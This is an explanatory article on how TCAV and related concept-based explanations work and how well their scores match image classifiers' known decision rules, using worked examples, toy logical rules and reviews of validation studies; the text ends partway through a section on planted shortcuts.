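# How well TCAV and related concept-based explanations recover a model's known decision rule

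## What do concept activation vectors and TCAV compute?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for explaining what a trained neural network responds to. An analyst picks a concept that people understand, such as stripes, and a class that the network can assign, such as "zebra". TCAV then computes a score between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the concept raises the network's output for that class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and tested it on standard image classifiers and a medical one. Researchers in medical imaging have since used it more widely. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) lists papers that use concept activation vectors on skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides.

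In the original TCAV work, Kim and colleagues tested a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight. That correction makes sense only if the score matches what the model computes, and nobody has an independent account of what a retinopathy model computes.

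### From pixels to concepts

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list a layer produces for one input is the layer's activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. At the end, the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation is the list of rates at which the logit changes when each entry of the activation rises slightly.

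When TCAV appeared, saliency maps were among the most popular explanations for image classifiers. A saliency map also uses gradients, but with respect to the pixels. For an image $x$, a class $k$ with logit $h_k$ and the pixel at position $(a,b)$, it displays

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}},$$

so that the pixels with the most influence light up. Kim and colleagues had two main complaints about this. A map covers one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about a whole class has to look through many maps by hand. And the user cannot choose the concept. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it remains unclear how much ears matter for the class "cat". Nicolson and colleagues put a related point briefly: a map shows where in the image the influence lies, but not what it is about that place that matters. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the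 stripes, the colours or the outline of the body.

TCAV also uses gradients, but it takes them along a direction inside the network that represents a concept, rather than with respect to a single pixel. It does this for all the pictures of a class rather than just one. The network needs no retraining, and the concept need not be among its training labels. Kim and colleagues give race and gender as examples, since the image classifier they tested had no labels for either.

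### The procedure

The analyst first collects concept examples, such as photographs of striped things, and negative examples, usually random photographs. Both sets can be small. For one test on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues gathered 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

The analyst then chooses a layer $l$, runs both sets through the network, and records the activation $f_l(x)$ of every example $x$. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer's output is a grid of width $w$ and height $h$ with $c$ numbers at each position. The analyst flattens this grid into a list of $w \times h \times c$ entries.

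On these activations the analyst trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$v \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0 \ \text{ for concept examples}, \qquad v \cdot f_l(x) + b \le 0 \ \text{ for negative examples}.$$

The points where the expression equals zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept's side. The boundary rarely separates the groups perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of such probes at 80 to 95%.

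The concept examples have now done their work, and the analyst turns to inputs of the class in question, here photographs of zebras. Write $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the logit of class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at input $x$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

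The middle expression defines the sensitivity as the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves a tiny step along the CAV. The expression on the right computes it by multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products. A sensitivity of 0.4 means that a step of length 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.004. The formula covers only small steps in the activation, and the image itself stays unchanged.

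Last, the analyst counts signs. If the analyst has $n$ inputs of class $k$, and the conceptual sensitivity is above zero for $n_+$ of them, the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{n_+}{n},$$

the share of the class's inputs for which a step towards the concept raises the class's logit.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a layer's activation has only two numbers, and the probe for stripes gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The class has four test images.

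| Image | Gradient of the class logit | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. If the fourth gradient were (200, −100), the sensitivity would be 40 instead of 0.4, but the score would still be 0.75. If the third gradient were (1, −0.7), the sensitivity would rise only slightly, from −0.2 to 0.04, but the score would rise to 1. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 as a mostly positive, neutral and mostly negative influence. They also note that an input with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as one with a negative sensitivity, so a concept with no influence can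 also produce a score of 0.

*Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* is a tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation methods. It applies TCAV to 50 zebra photographs at three layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The tutorial compares a concept set of 120 striped images with each of two sets of random images. With the first random set, sensitivity to stripes was positive for all 50 photographs at every layer. With the second, it was positive for 49 of 50 at two layers and for all 50 at the third. Captum also reports a magnitude, which takes the size of the sensitivities into account. At one layer the TCAV score was 1.0 with both random sets, but the magnitude was 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other.

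### Relative CAVs

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions, and an analyst may want to know which of the two concepts matters more. Kim and colleagues proposed relative CAVs for this purpose. The analyst trains the probe on examples of concept $C$ against examples of concept $D$ instead of random photographs, and the resulting vector $v_{C,D}^l$ points away from $D$ and towards $C$. With three textures, the negative examples for stripes are the dotted and meshed images together. The well-known finding that stripes matter for zebras comes from comparisons of this type.

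A high relative score for stripes against dots suggests that stripes favour the class more than dots do, but stripes may still lower the class's logit. Suppose that a step towards stripes lowers the logit by 1 and an equal step towards dots lowers it by 3. Following the relative vector means adding stripes and removing dots, which changes the logit by about −1 + 3 = 2. The sensitivity is therefore positive even though stripes lower the logit. With two concepts, swapping them reverses the vector, so the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero.

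### Ruling out meaningless vectors

Training a probe on two sets of random photographs still produces a vector, and that vector has a TCAV score. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a significance test. The analyst trains the probe many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random negative examples each time, and computes a TCAV score for each run. The analyst then uses a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score lies further from 0.5 than the spread between runs would explain. A score of 0.5 represents no relation, on the assumption that a meaningless direction should agree with the gradient about as often as it opposes it. Kim and colleagues also made the threshold stricter with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses, here two. In their zebra experiment, the test ruled out the concept "dotted" at one layer of GoogLeNet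 where it had received a high score. With enough runs, however, even a trivial departure from 0.5 becomes significant.

Later work often replaces the fixed 0.5 with a measured baseline. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept examples and a different random set, and then train further CAVs on pairs of random sets. They compare the scores of the two kinds of CAV using Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and a concept passes if the p-value is below 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs is the null score, which they report is often very close to 0.5. If the null score is 0.6, however, a concept score of 0.6 does not distinguish the concept from random examples.

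The Captum tutorial stays close to the original test, even though it compares the scores for stripes with the scores for the random sets. It takes both scores from the same probes, so the vector for a random set is the stripes vector reversed, and the paired scores are, for example, 0.98 and 0.02, or 1 and 0. Testing whether the two groups have different averages is therefore equivalent to testing whether the average score for stripes differs from 0.5, using four runs instead of 500.

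### Encoded and used

The procedure yields two numbers that people easily confuse. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples indicates whether the concept is encoded, meaning that it can be read from the activations. The sensitivities concern whether the concept is used, meaning that changing it changes the output. Schnoor and colleagues make the same distinction.

In the constructed example, the layer can encode stripes perfectly without the class logit responding to them at all. Suppose the probe with the CAV (0.6, 0.8) classifies every held-back image correctly, and the gradient of the class logit is (0.8, −0.6) for every input. The gradient is then at a right angle to the CAV, so each sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

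This happens in trained networks too. In controlled tests on synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the network's task did not require it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), which studies the language model BERT, treats being able to extract a property as necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study breaks the probe's vector into smaller features and switches groups of them off. Switching off features to which both the probe and the model's output were sensitive flipped the output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

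Removing a direction from a model's activations is a more direct test of whether the model uses it than computing a gradient. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an approach by Elazar and colleagues that removes the probe's direction and measures how much the model's performance changes. TCAV instead measures the effect of an infinitesimal step along the direction. Both methods test the direction that the probe found, so their results apply to the concept only if that direction represents it.

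A TCAV score can also mislead someone who doesn't check the probe's accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for medical concepts on a melanoma classifier. With random images as negative examples, the probes were 50 to 65% accurate, where 50% is guessing. Accuracy rose to 60 to 75% when the negative examples were images labelled as lacking the concept. The two sets of vectors gave similar TCAV scores. Since a nearly useless probe can produce a score similar to a better probe's, TCAV scores need to be reported with probe accuracy.

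Kim and colleagues also used the classifier's accuracy as a rough guide to where in a network a concept becomes available. Colours were easy to detect at every layer of the networks they studied, while more abstract concepts, such as objects, became easier to detect in higher layers.

### What the analyst decides

The formulas leave several choices to the analyst. The analyst picks the concept examples and the negative examples, which determine what the vector contrasts. The original method allows any linear classifier as the probe, and there are other ways to obtain a CAV, such as subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The gradient calculation can also vary. The Captum tutorial uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path up to the activation instead of taking it at a single point. The analyst also chooses the number of runs, the baseline and the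 threshold for the significance test.

The choice of layer can restrict the TCAV score for a single CAV to 0 or 1. This happens when only averaging and a linear step lie between the layer and the logit, because the gradient is then the same for every input and all the sensitivities share one sign. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers for this reason, and in their experiments on synthetic images they use only layers where the probe reaches at least 90% accuracy.

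Together, these decisions can change TCAV's results for the same network. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran their own implementation of TCAV and Captum's, with its default settings, on melanoma classifiers and control networks. Of Captum's scores, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1, which they attribute to the constant gradient in the last layers. The average rank correlation between the two implementations was 0.41, where 1 means an identical ordering of the concepts.

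## What is a known decision rule, and what score should it produce?

If two implementations of TCAV rank the same network's concepts differently, comparing the rankings doesn't show which is more accurate. Judging accuracy requires knowing the model's decision rule, meaning how its output depends on the concepts, from evidence other than TCAV. It also requires knowing what score a correct method would give for that rule. For some very simple rules, even without estimation error, TCAV's formula does not give the scores most people would expect, namely a high score for a concept that matters and a low or neutral one for the rest.

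### Four ways to know the rule

One way to get a known decision rule is to write it before training the network. A researcher generates images, labels them by a stated rule such as "contains a striped triangle", and trains a network until it makes almost no errors. Nicolson and colleagues designed their synthetic Elements images so that a network could reach high accuracy only by using the concepts correctly. But the network may still have learned a different rule, because high accuracy shows only that its rule agrees with the labeling rule on the images in the dataset.

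Suppose each image contains one object and every red object is a triangle. A network that accepts "striped, and either triangular or red" then makes the same predictions on this dataset as one that accepts "striped and triangular". The two rules differ only on red striped objects that are not triangles, and the dataset contains none, so a perfect test result does not show which rule the network learned. Nicolson and colleagues face this problem in one version of Elements, where they infer from an absence of errors that the network probably does not use red. Their expected scores assume, in a footnote, that the model uses each concept correctly, but that assumption can fail. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars and found that it relied partly on colour, which matched the class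 99% of the time but was not used to label the images.

A tester can also remove a cue and see whether accuracy falls. Kim and colleagues did this with networks trained on captioned pictures, and treated accuracy on the pictures without captions as an "approximated ground truth". *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) compares explanation methods, including TCAV, with the drop in accuracy when a common feature is removed from the test images. Removing a cue tests the network rather than the dataset, but accuracy is a coarse measure, because a logit can fall from 9 to 2 without changing the prediction. If the cues are redundant, so that the picture and the caption are each enough, accuracy also stays high without the caption even though the network uses it.

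Testing each cue alone is more informative, and *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the caption test this way. If the network succeeds with either cue alone, either is sufficient. If it fails with each alone, it may need both, or it may perform badly because it wasn't trained on images with a cue removed.

Counterfactual edits give more direct evidence. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) run the model on two copies of an image, one with the concept and one without, and take the difference in prediction as the ground truth. They changed the contrast of lymph node tissue photographs by 3%, which a person would barely notice. Edits can also supply combinations missing from a dataset, such as the red striped square.

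The result then depends on the quality of the edit. Pfau and colleagues object that pasting objects onto backgrounds produces unrealistic pictures, which a network may respond to differently than ordinary ones. Generative models make smoother edits but also reproduce correlations from their training data. Goyal and colleagues warn that a model trained on street scenes may add cars when the user tries to add bicycles.

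When testers change one concept in a text, they must also decide what else should change. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit causal model of how the text is produced. It changes one concept, lets the change spread to whatever depends on it, and has a language model write the altered text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others. These conventions can give different answers for the same model being tested. For example, if more work experience in a job application also brings a more senior job title, *LIBERTy* counts the title's effect as part of the effect of experience.

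The remaining approach is to use a task whose correct output can be calculated. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study a small transformer that reads symbols from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between three unseen states and emits symbols as it goes. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the past only through the belief state, the probabilities of the three unseen states given the symbols so far. A known function $g$ turns any belief state into the correct prediction. The researchers shift the network's activation so that its represented belief $f$ should move by a chosen amount $\delta f$, and compare the resulting output $\tilde y$ with the calculated one:

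$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde y - g(f+\delta f)\|^2\big].$$

This gives a numerical target for every shift, including shifts between input values that the data contain, but few tasks allow it. Because $g$ describes an ideal predictor, a mismatch may come from the network as well as from the vector under test. Even the best vectors gave only partial control of the output. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning that interventions can push activations to values that never occur naturally, activating pathways the network does not normally use. They reduce this risk by moving only between valid belief states.

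They adapt the method to the language model Llama-2-7B by copying one component of the model's activation for one named person into its activation for another. The output should then move towards the first person's decade of birth. This expected result is less certain, because they base it on the person's true birth year rather than the year the model would give.

### The causal concept effect

Counterfactual edits lead to a quantity with which a concept score can be compared. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $c$ that is either present (1) or absent (0) as

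$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(c=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid do(c=0)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The notation $do(c=1)$ means that someone switches the concept on in the process that generates the inputs, whatever its value would otherwise have been. For a concept with several values, such as colour, the same formula compares two of the values.

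Switching a concept on or off can give a different effect from comparing inputs that already have the concept with inputs that don't. Suppose a network outputs 1 when concept $b$ is present and 0 otherwise. Concepts $a$ and $b$ each appear in half the images, and they match in 90% of them. The average output is 0.9 for images with $a$ and 0.1 for images without it, a difference of 0.8. But switching $a$ while leaving $b$ unchanged never changes the output, so the causal concept effect of $a$ is 0.

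The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, turning a red object blue also makes it no longer red. The effect also depends on how the images are made, since pasting a cut-out of a car into an image is a different intervention from photographing a street with a car in it. Finally, an average can hide opposite effects on different inputs. *Walk the Talk?* defines effects for a single input partly for this reason, as the explanations it evaluates concern individual questions.

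### A derivative is a different quantity

TCAV's conceptual sensitivity is the slope of the logit at the input's current activation. The causal concept effect compares the model's output when the concept is present with its output when the concept is absent. Most zebra photographs already contain stripes, so the sensitivity measures the effect of slightly more stripes, which can differ from the effect of having stripes at all.

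A constructed logit shows how far apart the two can be. Let $a$ be the amount of the concept in the activation, 0 when absent and 1 when present, and let the logit be

$$h(a) = 3a - 2a^2, \qquad h'(a) = 3 - 4a.$$

Switching the concept on raises the logit from $h(0)=0$ to $h(1)=1$, but the slope at $a=1$ is $-1$. If every input of the class has the concept, every sensitivity is negative and the TCAV score is 0, even though the concept raises the logit.

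A longer step can also miss the effect. Pfau and colleagues replace the slope with the change in output after a step of fixed length along the concept vector, which allows for curvature. In the example, a step of length 1 from $a=1$ leads to $a=2$, a value that no input has, and the logit falls from 1 to $-2$. To recover the effect, the analyst would have to step backwards from $a=1$ to $a=0$, which requires knowing that the concept is already present and how large a step would remove it.

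*Cause and Effect* (2021) reports a suspicious result from AlexNet, a trained image classifier. The training images had captions, and the caption "cat" was by design inconsistent with the class "dog". Yet the derivative of the dog output along the vector for the cat caption was positive on every sample. The paper concludes that directional derivatives are not a reliable explanation. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a vector that failed to capture the caption would give the same result. A poor linear fit is a less likely cause, since a nonlinear concept classifier gave similar values. Comparing the network's outputs on the same pictures with different captions would be a more decisive test.

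### AND, OR and XOR

Assume now that the vector is perfect and the whole formula is known. A layer's activation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. The logit $f(a,b)$ is 1 for inputs in the class and 0 for others, and the combinations of $a$ and $b$ in the class are equally frequent. The CAV for $a$ is $(1,0)$, so the sensitivity to $a$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$.

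With $b$ held fixed, each of the three formulas below is linear in $a$, so its derivative with respect to $a$ equals $f(1,b)-f(0,b)$, the exact effect of switching $a$ on for that input. Any odd result therefore comes from how TCAV counts positive derivatives, not from curvature.

Under an AND rule, the class requires both concepts:

$$f = ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = b.$$

Only the input $(1,1)$ belongs to the class, and its sensitivity is 1. The TCAV score for $a$ is 1, as expected.

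Under an OR rule, either concept is enough:

$$f = a + b - ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - b.$$

The class now contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, with sensitivities 1, 0 and 0. One of the three sensitivities is positive, so the score is 1/3. Because this is below 0.5, $a$ appears to work against the class, even though $a$ is sufficient for the class and never lowers the logit.

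The figure of 1/3 is correct as a count, because switching $a$ makes a difference only when $b$ is absent, which happens in a third of the class's inputs. The mistake is comparing that count with 0.5, which makes concept $a$ seem harmful. Comparing it with a measured null score doesn't help much either, because the null score also averages 1/3 and $a$ then seems meaningless. The full gradients at the three inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so a random direction has an even chance of a positive sensitivity at the first two and no chance at the last, for an average score of $(1/2+1/2+0)/3 = 1/3$.

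The OR score also changes with the mix of inputs, even though the model's formula stays the same. If 80% of the class's inputs show both concepts, 10% show only $a$ and 10% show only $b$, each concept scores 0.1.

Under an XOR rule, the class requires exactly one of the concepts:

$$f = a + b - 2ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - 2b.$$

The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have sensitivities 1 and $-1$, so the score is 0.5, even though switching $a$ changes the output for every input. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a score near 0.5 as implying "no consistent effect". That is true here, but an analyst would probably take it to mean that $a$ is irrelevant.

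The causal concept effect also misses the role of $a$ in XOR. Over all four combinations, the average output is 0.5 whether $a$ is on or off, so the effect is 0. Yeh and colleagues extend the example to any number of independent concepts joined by XOR. The model's output can be predicted perfectly from all the concepts together, but no better than by guessing if any one is missing. To address this, they measure how well a whole set of concepts recovers the model's predictions.

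### Linear models

When the logit is a linear function of the activation, as in the last layers of many networks, a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV*. For an activation $z$ and a logit $w \cdot z + \beta$, with fixed weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$, the sensitivity to a CAV $v$ is $w \cdot v$ for every input, so the score depends only on the sign of $w \cdot v$.

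Suppose a model's logit is $5a + 0.01b$. Its sensitivity is always 5 to $a$ and 0.01 to $b$. Both are positive, so both concepts score 1, even though $a$ has five hundred times the effect of $b$. More data would not make the scores differ.

| Logit and concept | Sensitivities in the class | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity | Causal concept effect over all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, concept $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
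| OR, concept $a$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| XOR, concept $a$ | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $5a+0.01b$, concept $a$ | 5 for every input | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| $5a+0.01b$, concept $b$ | 0.01 for every input | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

AND and OR have the same causal concept effect when averaged over all four combinations of the two concepts, but their TCAV scores lie on opposite sides of 0.5. This is partly because TCAV uses only inputs from the class being explained. A tester who judges TCAV scores against causal effects therefore has to average those effects over the same inputs.

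A network can also make OR decisions with the linear logit $a+b-0.5$, which is positive whenever at least one concept is present. Concept $a$ then scores 1 instead of the 1/3 in the earlier OR result, although both networks accept and reject the same inputs. A known decision rule therefore does not by itself determine the correct TCAV score, which also depends on how the logit varies around the inputs.

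AND is a safer choice of rule because the linear logit $a+b-1.5$, which also makes AND decisions, gives the same score of 1 as the product $ab$. No linear logit can make XOR decisions. It would have to be positive at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but not at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and any linear function has the same sum over the first two points as over the last two.

### What the sign can express

Even with a perfect vector, a score built from signs can show only the direction of a concept's influence, and only when that direction is the same across the class. For example, the rule "$a$ and not $b$" has the logit $a(1-b)$. The only input in the class is $(1,0)$, where the sensitivities are 1 for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$. The resulting scores, 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, describe the rule correctly.

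But a concept can score 1 whether the class requires it or it is merely sufficient, as $a$ does under both AND and the linear version of OR. It can also score 1 whether its weight is large or tiny. A score of 0 can mean that the concept has a negative influence or none. An intermediate score means that the concept helps on some inputs and hinders or does nothing on others, and these cases can't be separated using the score alone.

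### What magnitudes would repair

Kim and colleagues pointed out that a different metric could account for the size of the sensitivities. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines one, the average sensitivity over all inputs that the model assigns to the class. With a perfect vector, this metric distinguishes 5 from 0.01 in the linear model. It also corrects the result for OR, where $a$ averages 1/3 and random directions average 0, so $a$ appears as a positive influence. For XOR, the average is still 0 because 1 and $-1$ cancel. Averaging the absolute values would give 1 and show that $a$ matters, but not in which direction.

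The smoothed score in α-TCAV takes a middle course. Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the value climbs from 0 to 1. A sensitivity of zero counts as one half, so a concept with no influence scores 0.5 instead of 0. With $\alpha=1$, the OR score for $a$ becomes

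$$\frac{\Phi(1)+\Phi(0)+\Phi(0)}{3} \approx \frac{0.84+0.5+0.5}{3} \approx 0.61,$$

which is on the correct side of neutral. In the linear model, the weights 5 and 0.01 give about 1.00 and 0.50. For XOR the score remains 0.5 whatever the value of $\alpha$, because $\Phi(\alpha)+\Phi(-\alpha)=1$.

Ranking concepts by sensitivity magnitude can also mislead because a CAV has length 1, and a step of that length may represent a large change in one concept and a small change in another. Suppose a layer stores concept $a$ as an entry that is 0 when absent and 10 when present, with a logit weight of 0.5, and concept $b$ as an entry that is 0 or 0.1, with a logit weight of 1. Switching $a$ on raises the logit by 5, and switching $b$ on raises it by 0.1. The sensitivities are 0.5 and 1, so ranking by magnitude puts $b$ first even though it has much less effect on the logit. In a linear model, multiplying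 each sensitivity by the distance between "absent" and "present" would correct this, but the analyst has to estimate that distance.

Sensitivities also depend on whether the output is a logit or a probability. In a two-class model with a single logit, converting the logit to a probability keeps the sign of each sensitivity but shrinks its size where the model is confident. At a logit of 5, the probability changes only about 0.0066 times as fast as the logit. With more than two classes, the sign can also change, because a step that raises a class's logit can lower its probability if the step raises another class's logit more.

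No measure of $a$ alone, signed or unsigned, can describe how $a$ combines with $b$. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, 2026) criticizes existing causal methods for explaining predictions only by single concepts. It proposes erasing concepts from the model's representation to search for the smallest sets that are causally relevant to an outcome. When an input contains both $a$ and $b$, erasing either concept changes the decision under an AND rule, while under an OR rule both must be erased.

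## For which known rules has TCAV given the right answer?

Researchers have trained image networks whose decision rules they largely controlled and compared TCAV scores with those rules. The scores matched the rules for captions, pasted objects, combinations of shape and texture, and planted hospital tags. They did not reveal a network's reliance on a blurred background, or a shortcut that the analyst had not thought to test.

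### Captions on photographs

To test TCAV against a known truth, Kim and colleagues trained networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written at the bottom. The networks could use either the image or the caption. The noise level $p$ was the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. At $p=0$ every cab had the caption "cab", so a network could learn to recognise the word and ignore the car.

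The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and measured each one's accuracy on pictures without captions. For each class, they then trained one probe on the pictures and another on the captions. In the caption examples, they randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption so that only the word was recognisable.

For cabs, all four networks remained accurate without captions, and the picture had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score rose with the noise level.

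The cucumber result is more informative than the cab result, since a method that gave every picture a high score would also have passed the cab test. But it comes from four networks and one class, and Kim and colleagues compare the two curves by eye. Their accuracy test also can't rule out that a network used the caption as well as the picture.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 online workers to answer the same question using saliency maps. Each worker looked at one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two types of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they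 were wrong as when they were right.

The experiment doesn't compare the two methods on equal terms, because people had to interpret the saliency maps, whereas the researchers checked the TCAV scores against accuracy. It shows that these maps were a poor way to communicate the networks' behaviour, but not that people would have done better with TCAV scores.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim compare a concept's importance between two networks instead of trying to establish its importance to one. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for every pairing. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%,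 about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

A dog should therefore score higher in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV produced the largest difference of all the methods tested, just ahead of Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses the last convolutional layer. The direction of the difference is good evidence for TCAV, but its size is weaker evidence, because counting signs tends to push scores towards 0 or 1. This widens the gap between two networks even if their reliance on the concept differs only slightly.

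Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was for identifying a scene. They trained ten scene networks and pasted a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the class if it appears only in bamboo forests, but doesn't help distinguish scenes if it appears in all of them. They measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

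| Scene classes with a dog | Accuracy with dog (%) | Accuracy without dog (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| 2 | 98 | 77 | 21 |
| 3 | 96 | 81 | 15 |
| 4 | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| 5 | 96 | 78 | 18 |
| 6 | 95 | 81 | 14 |
| 7 | 92 | 93 | −1 |
| 8 | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| 9 | 92 | 93 | −1 |
| 10 | 95 | 93 | 2 |

Of all the methods, TCAV had the highest correlation with the drop in accuracy. However, the drop is 14 to 21 points for the first six networks and close to zero for the other four, so a method could achieve a high correlation by separating these two groups without ranking the networks correctly within either.

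TCAV did poorly in the same kind of comparison on another dataset. *Best of both worlds* (2021) reports the difference between two models' scores on the BARS test set for two concepts, orientation and colour, at three layers each. In five of the six cases, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 1, so it included both no difference and the largest possible one. In the sixth case, the difference was always 0. A variant of the score gave median differences between 0.33 and 0.56, with much narrower intervals. One likely reason for TCAV's poor result is that it counts signs, so a small change in the vector can turn a score of 1 into 0.

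### Striped triangles

The Elements dataset of Nicolson and colleagues allows stricter tests because its classes follow written rules. Each image contains four objects, and the researchers set every object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. Each combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", is a class, and one image can belong to several classes. To recognise "striped triangles", a network has to find both concepts in the same object, so a striped square next to a plain triangle does not count.

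The networks are small, with six convolutional layers, and the one for the standard dataset reached 99.98% accuracy on new images. The concept examples are also simple. For "red", each image contains four red objects with random shapes and textures, and the negative examples are ordinary images from the dataset.

In one version, every combination of three colours, four shapes and three textures is equally likely. For the class "striped triangles", only the stripes and triangle concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers. This test is more demanding than the caption experiment, which had only two cues to tell apart, because any of the other eight concepts could have wrongly scored high.

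Nicolson and colleagues also tested rules that involve position, such as "striped triangles on the left". A CAV can represent position because it has a separate set of entries for each place in a convolutional layer's grid. To see which places matter, the researchers compute the length of the CAV's entries at each position $(a,b)$, where $d$ runs over the channels:

$$s_{a,b} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{a,b,d}^2}.$$

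If this length is close to zero in the right half of the grid, the gradients there contribute almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity. The researchers obtained such vectors from examples with the concept only on the left, and right-hand vectors from examples with it only on the right.

For "striped triangles on the left", the left-hand vectors for stripes and triangle scored high, as did the ordinary vectors without a fixed position. The right-hand vectors often did not differ significantly from the null score. The rule predicts this pattern, which shows more than a plain "stripes" score could. However, some layers gave a different result, and a non-significant score is only weak evidence that the network ignores a concept. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, because its description of the dataset has triangle classes only for the top and bottom halves of the image and left and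 right classes only for squares.

### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Detecting shortcuts is among the most practical uses of an explanation method, and it is easy to test because researchers can plant a shortcut themselves. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one group.

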